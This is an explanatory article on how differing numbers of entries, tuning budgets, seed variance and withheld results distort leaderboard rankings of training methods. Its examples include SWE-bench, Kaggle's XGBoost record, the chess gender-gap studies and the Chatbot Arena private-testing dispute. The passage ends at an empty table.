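# How the number of entries and unequal tuning distort leaderboard comparisons of training methods

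## What a leaderboard score measures

A leaderboard is a public table that ranks machine-learning models by their score on a shared test. Each row, or entry, gives the score of one trained model or one system built around a model. The SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, for example, ranks AI coding systems by the share of 500 real software problems they solve. People use leaderboards to choose a model, but also as evidence about training methods, the procedures that produce models. If the top entry used a certain optimizer or safety technique, it seems like the one to use. However, a ranking of entries is much weaker evidence about training methods than it appears to be.

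A model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs fit a body of example data. Before training, the team chooses other settings, called hyperparameters, such as the size of each step (the learning rate), the number of examples used in each step, and the length of training. Searching for good hyperparameters is called tuning, and a team's tuning budget is the number of settings it tries or the amount of computing it uses to try them. Training also involves random choices, such as the starting values of the weights and the order of the examples. A number called the seed determines these choices, so the same training method and hyperparameters with a different seed produce a different model with a different score.

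A team that has tried twenty settings has twenty candidate models and must pick one. It compares them on a validation set, which is data kept out of training for this purpose. Because the team chose the model for its validation score, that score overstates how well the model performs, so the final measurement needs fresh data, called the test set. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, summarizes the procedure as splitting the data, letting people do anything they like with the training part, and ranking the results on the test part.

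The last term is the baseline, the existing method that a new one has to beat. Baselines also need tuning. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes AlgoPerf, a competition between training algorithms. The organizers tuned a separate baseline for each of the competition's two sets of rules.

### Three questions, one ranking

Readers put three questions to the same table:

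- Which entry is best?
- What does a training method typically yield?
- What does a method yield for a stated budget of tuning and compute (the amount of calculation)?

Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, used two imaginary companies to show the difference between evaluating a single trained model, such as a leaderboard entry, and evaluating the method that trains it. One company sells an instrument that classifies blood cells. It builds one finished model into the device, so it only needs to know how good that model is. The other sells an email program that learns to filter each customer's junk mail. It ships the learning procedure, and every customer ends up with a different model. This company needs to know how good the resulting filters usually are, and one excellent filter from the laboratory is little evidence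 of that.

For finished models, leaderboards have a decent record. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay points out that popular image-recognition models rank in largely the same order on different datasets, even though the scores themselves do not carry over. (It is less sanguine about language models on benchmarks that pool many tasks, where adding a few weak models can reorder the leaders.)

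Single scores are less reliable for comparing training methods than for comparing trained models. In *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, Reimers and Gurevych (2018) compared a method with itself. They trained one neural-network recipe for labelling words in text 100,000 times on each of seven tasks, changing only the seed. They then split the models at random into two groups, treated the groups as rival methods, and compared one model from each using a standard test of whether chance in the test items could explain the gap. The difference was significant in 11% to 34% of pairs, depending on the task, although the test was set to give false alarms in only 5% of cases. When each side trained 50 models and entered the one with the best validation score, the false alarm rate was still 9% to 29%. Comparing 25 runs with 25 runs reduced it to about 5%.

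Two models trained with the same recipe often differ in quality, and the significance test correctly detected such a difference. The error is to treat a result about the models as a result about the training method.

Which method is better can also depend on the tuning budget. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) compared logistic regression, a simple statistical model, with a convolutional neural network at sorting sentences into five grades of sentiment, trying 50 random hyperparameter settings for each. The best single model was a neural network, so the network would have ranked first on a leaderboard, but logistic regression did better on average across the settings. Logistic regression is also the better choice for someone who can run fewer than about ten trials, while the network is better with more. All of these results are correct, but a leaderboard that reports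 only the top score would show just the first.

AlgoPerf is unusual because its entries are training algorithms and its rules fix the tuning budget. One set of rules allows each algorithm five tuning trials per task and counts the fastest one. The other allows no outside tuning, so an algorithm must use the same settings on every task or spend its own running time finding better ones. Kasimbeg and colleagues found that the winner of the no-tuning contest would have come eighth against the algorithms that had five trials, so both ranks are correct, but only for their respective budgets.

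Most leaderboards hold much less constant. SWE-bench's full Verified table mixes simple agents with systems that make several attempts at a problem and review them. The project also runs language models inside the same minimal agent, which makes the comparison between models fairer but doesn't show how many training runs or how much tuning went into each model.

### What goes into a score

A score on a test set is an estimate. As Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Accounting for multiplicity in machine learning benchmark performance*, put it, the number belongs to a sample, while the interest is in performance on the whole population the sample came from (and the highest of many such estimates tends to be too high). Call performance on that population the entry's true score: the share of items it would get right given an endless supply of items of the same kind. The measured score then has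 these parts:

measured score = true score of the entry + test luck

true score of the entry = average for its method + effect of the team's choices + training luck

A model that turned out well because of a lucky seed really is a better model, and anyone who uses it benefits. But someone evaluating the training method should treat that luck as noise, because the next run will not repeat it.

Test luck is the easier part to calculate. Suppose an entry has probability *p* of getting a randomly drawn item right. Score each item 1 or 0, and a single item has variance *p*(1 − *p*). The average of *n* independent items has that variance divided by *n*. The square root gives the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the score:

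SE = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

For an entry that scores 70% on 500 items, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = √0.00042 ≈ 0.0205, or about 2 percentage points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends printing the standard error beside every score and taking 1.96 standard errors either way as a 95% interval. Here the interval runs from about 66% to 74%. The next table repeats the calculation for a score of 70% on tests of several sizes.

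| Test set | Items | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 8.4 | ±16.4 |
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | 164 | 3.6 | ±7.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 2.0 | ±4.0 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 5,000 | 0.6 | ±1.3 |

Halving the error takes four times as many items. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) resampled the data for three classification tasks and found roughly the spread that the formula predicts.

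Test luck in language models comes from both the choice of questions and the randomness of the answers. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so they can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance into these two parts. With one answer per question, the formula above covers both. On a short test, the randomness of the answers alone can change the score a lot. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that when nine models were evaluated 20 times each, their scores varied by 5 to 15 points between runs. The widest swings were on AIME 2024, where one more correct answer is worth about 3 points.

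The formula assumes that items are independent, but often they are not. Miller gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage tends to miss several of its questions, and accounting for this tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. SWE-bench Verified draws its problems from 12 software projects, so 2 points probably understates the standard error when the score is used to measure skill at fixing software in general.

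A standard error also doesn't cover faults in the test itself. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reports an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one model had not solved consistently. The audit found material faults in 59.4% of them. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could recall details of some problems or their solutions from training, and it stopped reporting scores on the test. A "true score", as used here, describes only performance on the test, including the effects of its faults.

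Training luck has no such formula, so the only way to measure it is to train again. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the researchers retrained a model with the same data, hyperparameters and number of steps, changing only the seed. The size of their test, 1,000 items, implied an uncertainty of ±3.4 points, and the variation between retrained copies was roughly twice as large. Until then, they had been reporting differences between recipes that were smaller than the variation between copies trained with the same recipe.

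Other measurements show less variation. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), a study of AI agents that train a small language model, reports standard deviations across three seeds for tests in five fields. Most are between one and three points, and the largest is 6.9. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the individual figures deserve little weight, but the general range is believable.

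The team's tuning choices also add random variation to the score. Bouthillier and colleagues repeated whole hyperparameter searches, each with 200 trials, holding every other source of randomness fixed. The searches selected different hyperparameters, and the resulting scores varied about as much as they did when the starting weights changed. The researchers found that the total variation from all sources was about as large as the typical published improvement on the same tasks.

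### Methods A and B

A made-up leaderboard can show how these parts affect a comparison, because we know the right answer in advance. Suppose the test has 500 items and two methods have entries on it. Method A is popular and has 100 entries, whose true scores average 70. Method B is newer and has 10 entries, whose true scores average 72, so B is the better method.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
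| Number of entries | 100 | 10 |
| Mean true score | 70 | 72 |
| Standard deviation of measured scores | 3 | 3 |
| of which test luck | 2 | 2 |
| of which real differences between entries | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The last two rows do not add up to 3 because the spreads from independent sources of chance combine by their squares. Subtracting 2² from 3² leaves 5, and the square root of 5 is about 2.2. The 2 points of test luck are the standard error for a score of 70% on 500 items. The 2.2 points are the spread in true score between entries of the same method, from training luck and the teams' choices together, and are small compared with the measurements above. We also assume that all the scatter follows a bell curve and that every entry, of either method, had the same tuning and compute.

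The example simplifies by treating each entry's test luck as independent, which overstates the noise in comparisons. Under that assumption, test luck gives the gap between two entries a standard error of about 2.8 points. Real entries answer the same questions, so an easy set raises all their scores together. Wang found that on many tests the standard error of the gap between two models is only about as large as that of a single score, which would be 2 points here.

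If one entry of each method is picked at random, the A entry has the higher measured score 32% of the time and is actually the better model 26% of the time. Someone who compares single entries will therefore often prefer the worse method, though sometimes the entry they prefer really is the better model. Comparing averages is far more reliable, since the mean of B's 10 measured scores is higher than the mean of A's 100 about 98% of the time. A still has an advantage for the top row of the table, because it has ten times as many chances to get an unusually high score.

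## Count how many entries each method had

Elementary probability gives the size of A's advantage. Suppose *n* entries use the same method and their scores are independent draws from one distribution. Write F(x) for the probability that a single entry scores x or less. The best of the *n* entries scores x or less only if every one of them does, and the probabilities of independent events multiply:

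P(best of *n* ≤ x) = F(x)ⁿ

Method A's scores average 70 with a standard deviation of 3, so a single A entry has a 97.7% chance of scoring 76 or less. The chance that at least one entry scores above 76 is 21% with ten entries (1 − 0.977^10) and 90% with 100, even though the individual entries are no better. This rise in a method's best score, caused only by more entries using the method, is the population effect.

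It makes no difference whether one team makes 100 attempts or 100 teams make one each. Oakden-Rayner, in *AI competitions don’t produce useful models*, illustrates this with coins. A fair coin has about a 5% chance of landing heads at least eight times in ten flips, but if 100 people try it, someone will almost certainly manage it. A coin bent to land heads 60% of the time gets there in only 17% of tries, so the owner of the best coin in the room will usually lose to somebody in the crowd. (Oakden-Rayner offers his statistics only as an illustration.)

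If scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the expected best score is the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, and that multiple depends only on the number of entries. The last two columns apply this formula to methods A and B.

| Entries | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Method A (mean 70) | Method B (mean 72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0 | 72.0 |
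| 10 | 1.54 | 74.6 | 76.6 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 76.7 | 78.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 77.5 | 79.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 79.7 | 81.7 |

B's expected best score is two points higher than A's when both have the same number of entries. On the leaderboard, however, A has 100 entries and an expected best of 77.5, while B has 10 entries and an expected best of 76.6. The worse method therefore leads by 0.9 points on average and takes first place about two times in three. B would need 19 entries to match A's expected best.

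The multiple grows slowly with the number of entries. *Anyone for chess?* (Hjort, 2026) gives the approximation √(2 log *n*), with the natural logarithm. This has the right shape but is too high for groups of this size. For 100 entries it gives 3.03, while the exact value is 2.51. Going from 10 entries to 100 adds 0.97 standard deviations, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds 0.73. The count therefore matters most when one of the methods has only a few entries, as new methods usually do.

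Luck on the test set alone can raise the top score as the number of entries grows. Møllersen and Holsbø calculated the expected top score on a 3,000-item test for classifiers that all have a true accuracy of 90%. It is 91.35% with 100 classifiers and 91.73% with 1,000. A new classifier with a true accuracy of 91.05% would be better than all 1,000, but it would have only a one in ten chance of reaching 91.73%.

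If the two methods were identical, each of the 110 entries would be equally likely to come first, so A would hold the top place with probability 100/110, or 91%. It would fill the top three 75% of the time. As long as every entry has the same chance, these figures depend only on the number of entries from each method, and they hold even if the scores don't follow a bell curve.

### Copies, spread, tails and teams

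Real entries are rarely independent, because many teams start from a published solution and change a detail or two. Suppose A's 100 entries are really 20 distinct models with five near-identical copies of each. The best of 20 draws lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so A's expected best falls to 75.6, a point below B's. The comparison therefore depends on the number of distinct attempts. This is hard to tell from a table, but shared code or a common starting model can suggest which entries are near-copies.

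All the entries can also be equally similar to each other, for example when they all build on the same pretrained model. If each pair of entries has correlation ρ, Hjort's formula multiplies the population effect by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 reduces it by 29%. A standard deviation calculated from the leaderboard scores already includes this reduction, because the shared part moves all the scores together and doesn't add to the spread between them. Multiplying by √(1 − ρ) again would correct for the correlation twice.

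A difference in spread can matter more than a difference in the number of entries. If B's scores had a standard deviation of 3.6 instead of 3, its ten entries would have the same expected best as A's hundred. Hjort compares two countries whose people average 100 on some measure, with standard deviations of 15 and 16. By his formula, the *logarithm* of the first country's population must be about 14% larger than the second's for their top scores to match. The paper mistakenly describes this as a country 15% bigger. If the second country has 1,000 people, the first needs more than 2,000.

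Even when both methods have the same number of entries, the one with the lower average can rank first. If a variable method has a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 4, and a steady one has a mean of 72 and a standard deviation of 2, their expected best scores from 100 entries each are 80.0 and 77.0. A team that can train many models and keep the best one should prefer the variable method, provided the variation is in true scores and not mostly luck on the test.

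The shape of the distribution matters as well, because the best score comes from its upper tail. Three standard shapes give very different results:

| Shape of the distribution | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, with a hard upper limit (uniform) | 1.42 | 1.70 | 0.28 |
| Bell curve (normal) | 1.54 | 2.51 | 0.97 |
| Long upper tail (exponential) | 1.93 | 4.19 | 2.26 |

All figures are in standard deviations above the mean. If the standard deviation is 3 points, having ten times as many entries adds 0.8 points in the first row and 6.8 in the last. Scores close to 100% have little room to rise, so they behave more like the first row. A benchmark where most entries do poorly and a few use a trick that works is closer to the last row.

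Differences between teams are the hardest to deal with, because they aren't due to chance. Suppose some teams are so skilled or well funded that they add 3 points to any method they use. Twenty A entries from such teams would have an expected best of 78.6, higher than that of a hundred A entries from ordinary teams. If strong teams tend to choose A, its average rises along with its best score, and adjusting for the number of entries won't remove the difference. A fair comparison then requires the same teams, or at least teams with similar resources, to use both methods.

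### Comparing equal numbers

The direct repair for unequal counts is to ask how well the larger group would have done with fewer entries. Draw *k* of its *n* entries at random, note the best score, and average over every possible draw. Nobody has to carry out the draws, because simple counting gives the answer. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and call the *i*-th smallest x₍ᵢ₎. It is the best of the draw exactly when the draw includes it and takes the other *k* − 1 entries from the *i* − 1 scores below it. There are C(*i* − 1, *k* − 1) ways to do that, out of C(*n*, *k*) possible draws, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. Therefore:

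expected best of *k* = Σ x₍ᵢ₎ · C(*i* − 1, *k* − 1) / C(*n*, *k*), summed from *i* = *k* to *n*

Suppose one method has five entries, with scores of 68, 70, 71, 73 and 78, and a rival has two, with scores of 72 and 75. The first method leads the leaderboard by 78 to 75. To compare the methods at two entries each, we can average the best score over the ten possible pairs of the first method's entries. The best score is 78 in four pairs, 73 in three, 71 in two and 70 in one, so the expected best of two is 0.4 × 78 + 0.3 × 73 + 0.2 × 71 + 0.1 × 70 = 74.3, slightly below the rival's 75.

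On average, the best of ten entries scores 74.6 for A and 76.6 for B, which recovers the true difference of two points. The formula doesn't assume that scores follow a bell curve, and it limits the influence of A's top entry by giving it a weight of *k*/*n*, here 10%. B has only ten entries, so at *k* = 10 the formula returns their maximum. The best of ten scores with a standard deviation of 3 typically varies by about 1.8 points from one set of ten to another, so a single comparison at *k* = 10 could still give the wrong result.

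It is better to calculate the expected best for every *k* up to the size of the smaller group. At *k* = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as *k* grows it depends more and more on the upper tail. The curves can cross. In the example of the variable and the steady method, the steady one has the higher expected best for up to three entries, and the variable one from four onwards. (The same calculation works when the population consists of one team's tuning trials instead of many teams' entries.)

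*Analyzing Gender Gap in Chess* (Molas, 2023) uses a close variant of this method. It drops the bell curve because it fitted chess ratings poorly, and instead samples the actual ratings with repetition, so the same player can appear more than once. Repetition makes little difference when the sample is much smaller than the group, but when the sample is as large as the group, about 37% of samples miss the top player, so the estimate is too low.

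Comparing medians or other quantiles is even simpler. The median of A's scores should be about 70 and the median of B's about 72, however many entries each has. To compare good results rather than typical ones, we can use the score that the top tenth of entries exceed, which is about 73.8 for A and 75.8 for B. These estimates are imprecise when a method has few entries. The median of ten scores has a standard error of about 1.1 points here, and the top tenth of ten entries is a single entry, so we would again be relying on the best score. Medians also depend on which weak entries people submit. A popular method attracts beginners, whose entries lower its median without showing how well the method works when used competently.

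### Is popularity evidence of quality?

Someone could object that A's 100 entries may be evidence that it works well. Teams want to win, so if most of them choose A, they may have good reasons, and adjusting for the count ignores those reasons.

The objection holds when teams tried both methods on their own problems, chose independently, and could have used either about as easily. Suppose each team's private trial picks the better method 60% of the time. If 100 of 110 teams then chose A, that would be overwhelming evidence that A is better. But if one team picked A at random and the other 99 copied it, those 100 choices are no evidence for A. In the example, B is also the newer method, so teams that entered before its release could not have chosen it.

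Teams may also adopt A because it topped the last leaderboard, in which case citing both its wins and its popularity counts the same evidence twice. Even when popularity is good evidence, it is a separate argument from the scores and doesn't justify comparing the best of 100 entries with the best of 10.

XGBoost, a program that dominated data-science competitions in the mid-2010s, shows how hard this is to sort out. It uses gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before. *XGBoost* (Chen and Guestrin, 2016) describes the program and its record on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. In 2015, Kaggle's blog published 29 winning solutions, all from teams that finished in the top three of a contest. Seventeen used XGBoost, eight of them with no other kind of model. Eleven used deep neural networks, and many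 winners combined the two.

So 17 of the winning solutions, or 59%, used XGBoost. Whether this is evidence for XGBoost depends on what share of all entrants used it, which Chen and Guestrin do not report. If 30% of entrants used it, they won about 3.3 times as often as everyone else. If 59% did, the two groups won equally often. If 80% did, XGBoost users won only about a third as often as everyone else, which would be evidence against XGBoost.

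*Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025) provides the nearest thing to a count of entries by method. It analysed millions of notebooks (pieces of code with commentary) that Kaggle users have shared since 2015. XGBoost was the dominant package in public competition notebooks from 2015 to 2017, before a similar program, LightGBM, replaced it. That makes an XGBoost share as low as 30% less plausible, but it doesn't establish the actual share, because people who publish notebooks are not a random sample of entrants, and a team may load a package it doesn't use in its final entry.

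*The ASHRAE Great Energy Predictor III competition* (Miller, Arjunan and colleagues, 2020) has better numbers for a later contest, a 2019 Kaggle competition to predict the energy use of buildings, which drew 3,614 teams. Almost 84% of the 415 notebooks that contestants shared used gradient boosting trees. The technique also dominated the best solutions. A follow-up survey of contestants, *Gradient boosting machines and careful pre-processing work best* (2022), likewise found that it was the most used technique in high-performing solutions. But if 84% of all teams used gradient boosting and it gave them no advantage, there would still be a 42% chance that all five winning teams used it. The winners' choices in this contest are therefore weak evidence for the technique.

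Chen and Guestrin have stronger evidence from the 2015 KDD Cup, an annual data-mining contest, in which every team in the top ten used XGBoost. If XGBoost gave no advantage and 59% of entrants used it, all of the top ten would use it in about one contest in 200. If 84% used it, this would happen in about one contest in six, and more often if teams learned from each other. The paper also says the winning teams reported that combinations of many models beat a well-configured XGBoost only slightly. This report is more useful than any count of winners because it compares methods on the same problem.

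ATLAS's *Machine Learning Wins the Higgs Challenge* reports that Chen's team released XGBoost to the other contestants early in a particle-physics competition, and many adopted it. Chen had written it because his earlier research code was too slow. Chen and Guestrin report that it ran more than ten times faster than popular alternatives on a single machine, which also lets each user try more settings in the same time. A Kaggle competitor interviewed by Data-Mania started using it after seeing other people win with it. Some of XGBoost's popularity therefore came from its speed and earlier wins, rather than from independent judgments that it predicts better.

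### The chess study and its critics

Chess is a rare case in which researchers know the size of both groups and have a rating for every player. *Why are (the best) women so good at chess?* (Bilalić, Smallbone and colleagues, 2009) estimates how much of the rating gap between the best German men and the best German women comes from more men playing. The data covered over 120,000 players, about 113,000 of them men (Yong, 2008, *Why are there so few female chess grandmasters?*), or roughly 16 men for every woman. The paper calculates the gap that the difference in numbers alone would produce between the best man and the best woman, the second-best pair, and so on down to the hundredth. These expected gaps came to 96% of the real ones.

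If scores follow a bell curve, the expected best scores of two groups this large differ by only about 0.65 standard deviations. This gap is smaller than the 0.97 between 10 entries and 100, even though the ratio between the group sizes is higher, because multiplying the number of entries raises the expected best by less when a group is already large.

The main criticism was of their bell curve. *Scientific Explanations of the Performance Gender Gap in Chess and Science* (Brancaccio and Gobet, 2023), a review that shares an author with the original study, recounts the objections of the epidemiologist Michael Knapp. The model predicted a rating of 3010 for the strongest German player, but no German player was above 2700. With an error that large, the model is a poor guide to the gap between the best players in two groups.

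Knapp used ranks instead. He estimated the positions the best woman, the second-best woman and the rest would be likely to hold if men and women were shuffled at random into one list. Chassy (2023), in *Gender Differences*, describes this as sampling without replacement, the same kind of counting that gives the expected best of *k*. Knapp then compared the ratings at those positions with the women's real ratings and concluded that the difference in the numbers of men and women explains about two-thirds of the gap. Zaragatski (2014), in *Men, women and chess skill*, gives Knapp's range as 41% to 71%.

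Later studies using Knapp's method also found shares below 96%. Chassy found 73% among 140,367 active players worldwide. Brancaccio and Gobet cite a study of 24 countries in which the share ranged from 53% in Russia to 88% in Slovakia. Smerdon, in *Men, Women and Nigel Short 2*, objects that ranks discard information, because a 70-point gap between the first and second players counts the same as a one-point gap between the second and third. Molas draws random groups from the real ratings, which avoids both assuming a bell curve and losing this information.

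Part of the remaining gap could come from unequal spread, but the evidence conflicts. Brancaccio and Gobet describe one study that found more variation among men and another that found at least as much among women. Hjort examined all 15,424 active players rated 2100 or higher in January 2026. Men and women had similar medians (2211 and 2198), but men's ratings varied more (standard deviations of 120 and 98), and he concluded that variability was the main factor at the top. However, the difference he found could come from averages, spread or both, because a group with a higher average among all players would also tend to have a longer tail above a fixed threshold such as 2100.

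Ma (2020), in *What gender gap in chess?*, advises against focusing on the top players when the groups are so unequal, and anyone who does so must at least account for the group sizes. But Zaragatski points out that if weaker players give up more often, a group's size partly reflects how well its members were doing. A recent American study gives some reason to doubt that this explains much of the chess gap. Doggers reports in *Study Reveals New Insights Into Gender Gap In Chess* that girls and boys who start at the same age and rating go on to play at similar rates and levels.

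The same problem is harder to check on a leaderboard, because a team can choose not to publish a poor result. The published entries are then only those that teams kept from a larger, unknown number of attempts. For example, companies tested private model variants on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes.

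## Find out which results were withheld

Best-of-N selection means making N attempts and reporting only the highest-scoring one. It raises the top score just as N visible entries would.

Withholding results also distorts comparisons of averages and medians. Suppose each of method A's 100 published entries was the best of five private attempts, while each of B's ten teams made only one. The best of five draws is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so A's published scores would average about 73.5 instead of 70. A would then look better than B, whose average is still 72.

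The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, which later became LMArena and is now simply Arena.

### How Arena turns votes into scores

A visitor to Arena types a prompt and receives two answers from models that the platform chooses and labels only "A" and "B". According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor can then vote for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and sees the models' names only after voting.

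Ranking models by their share of wins would favour those that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model *i* a strength βᵢ and assumes that its chance of winning a vote depends only on the difference in strength:

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ))

A program finds the strengths under which the actual votes would have been most likely. Arena multiplies them by about 174 (400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10) and adds a constant, so that the scores look like chess ratings. If one model leads another by *D* points, its expected win rate against it is:

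1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

A model rated 17 points above its opponent is expected to win 52% of their votes, and one rated 100 points above is expected to win 64%. A model that wins half its votes against opponents rated 1300 is rated 1300, while one that wins 70% of its votes against opponents rated 1100 is rated only about 1247.

People often call these scores Elo ratings, after the chess system. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) points out that Elo gives recent games more weight, while Arena's calculation counts old and new votes equally, on the assumption that a model doesn't change.

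The leading models are very close together. When Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, looked at the table, the top model had a 58% win rate against the one in 20th place. That is a lead of about 56 points, or 3 points per place. The chance error is larger than that. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, derive the standard error for a model with *n* votes against evenly matched opponents:

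SE ≈ 347 / √*n*

With 3,000 votes it is 6.3 points, and with 1,000 votes it is 11.

The Bradley-Terry model fits worst when the two models being compared are closely related. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, examined 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores implied. They attribute this to voters judging near-copies only on the few details that differ. Correcting for this hardly changed the order of the leaderboard, so the problem is minor for ranking but matters more to a company that uses the scores to choose between its own variants.

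### The audit

*The Leaderboard Illusion* covers 243 models from 42 providers and about 2 million votes. Its authors had a stake in the leaderboard, since eight of the 13 worked at Cohere, a company whose models compete on Arena, and some had submitted models themselves. They began the study after noticing that one of their open models seemed to appear in fewer votes than proprietary rivals. When they asked the organizers, they learned that some companies were testing several variants in private.

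Arena removes private models from the data it releases, so Singh and colleagues used a script to look for them. From January to March 2025, the script took part in 5,864 battles (comparisons that end in a vote) and asked the models which models they were and who had trained them. This should not have affected the scores, because Arena discards votes in which a model reveals its identity. On the main leaderboard, the script found 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google, 7 from Amazon and none from academic labs. It found another 16 from Meta on the separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

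These counts rely on the models' answers about their own identity, which are sometimes wrong. Some of Arena's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT, and Nvidia's variants, which build on Meta's Llama, gave their name as Llama Nemotron. Seven of the 27 variants attributed to Meta were identified from only 18 answers in total. The counts also cover the period just before Meta released Llama 4, so companies with less to release at the time may look more restrained than they were. But Arena did not dispute the figure of 27 in its published reply, and excluding the seven doubtful variants would still leave 20.

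According to the abstract of the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, one model went public in second place on the leaderboard after the 27 private tests. Arena said in an April 2025 statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this entry, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was customized to please human voters. Arena then added the publicly downloadable version as a separate entry. The high score therefore belonged to a privately tested model that differed from the one most people would use.

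### How much does private testing gain?

Singh and colleagues estimated the gain with a simulation and live tests. In the simulation, a provider draws between 1 and 50 variants from a normal distribution with a mean of 1200 and publishes the best. They repeated this 100 times for each number of variants.

The revised paper still gives two different results for the same simulation. The main text reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while an appendix reports 50 points from 20. Dividing each gain by the multiple for the best of 10 or the best of 20 gives the standard deviation between variants that it requires, which is about 65 points for the first result and 27 for the second. We therefore cannot use the simulation to estimate how much providers gained on Arena unless we know how much their variants differed.

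The live tests used Cohere's own models. In March 2025 the researchers submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena they were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The researchers also submitted two variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

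LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the researchers left out the confidence intervals. It gives the scores of the two identical copies as 1069 ± 27 and 1054, the second with an interval of 18 points one way and 22 the other. If these are 95% intervals, the 15-point gap has a standard error of about 17 points. Two identical models would then differ by 15 points or more in over a third of such tests, so a gap this size is to be expected from luck.

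The result still matters, because a provider that can submit two copies and keep the luckier one gains an advantage. At the time, Arena's ranking took overlapping intervals into account, which limited the benefit. Hays and colleagues report that by early 2026 the ranking no longer allowed ties, so a few points gained by luck can now move a model up several places.

Luck is a less likely explanation for the 38-point gap between the two variants. If the intervals were about as wide as in the other test, the gap would be 2.2 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 3% of the time. The variants probably did differ in quality, at least as Arena's voters judge it, but one pair isn't enough to estimate how much variants usually differ.

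### Arena's reply

LMArena's other objections were these:

- **The simulation.** The variance is an arbitrary choice and has nothing to do with Arena.
- **The size of the gain.** Private testing adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and the effect fades to zero as new votes come in.
- **Access.** Any provider can test as many variants as it likes, capacity permitting, under a policy public since March 2024.
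- **Open models.** They account for 40.9% of the total on Arena, not the 8.8% that the paper reported.
- **Training on Arena's data.** The paper's claim of a 112% improvement comes from a different test.

Arena is right about the simulation. The 11 points are close to what Singh and colleagues get when they too assume that all the variants are equally good. Under that assumption, their appendix gives a gain of 17.7 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. That figure is too high because it relies on the same approximation as Hjort, and the exact multiple gives 14 points. So there is little disagreement about how much a provider can gain from luck alone.

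Both sides have a point about access to private testing. The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes LMArena as saying that it tries to satisfy all requests "within our capacity", and nothing suggests that it turned academic labs away. However, LMArena also promised in its reply that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every provider may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing policy hadn't made this clear. LMArena also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. But Cohere had submitted several of these for the study itself, after learning about private testing from LMArena's organizers, so the figure doesn't show that other small providers knew about it.

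The dispute about open models is mostly about which models count as open. The lower figure includes only fully open-source models. It excludes models such as Llama, whose weights anyone can download but whose licences are more restrictive. The revised paper attributes 8.9% of Arena's data to the fully open models and 29.7% to the others, for a total of 38.6%, which is close to Arena's number.

The last objection concerns the data that providers also get from private testing. Cohere's share of the prompts entered on Arena rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. To measure the effect of such data, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of it. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from Arena, the win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when it made up 70% of the training examples, which is the 112% improvement.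 This shows that the data can help a lot with the kind of prompts Arena's visitors write. As LMArena says, though, a language model judged these answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much the score on Arena itself would rise. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%.

### Fresh votes remove only the luck

Arena and its critics disagree most about variants that differ in quality. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note with Arena's comments on the simulation, objects that the simulation mixes the effect of choosing among models of different quality with chance error in their scores. The note calls helping to select the best model "part of a benchmark's job". Singh and colleagues count both effects as selection bias and stress that the first remains however many votes come in.

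Suppose a provider tests 27 variants, collects 3,000 votes for each and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score has a standard error of 6.3 points, and the highest of 27 scores is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. On average, the share of this gain that is due to luck equals the share of the variance in the scores that is due to luck.

| Standard deviation of the variants' true scores | Average gain from picking the best of 27 | Due to luck | Due to a better variant |
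|---|---|---|---|
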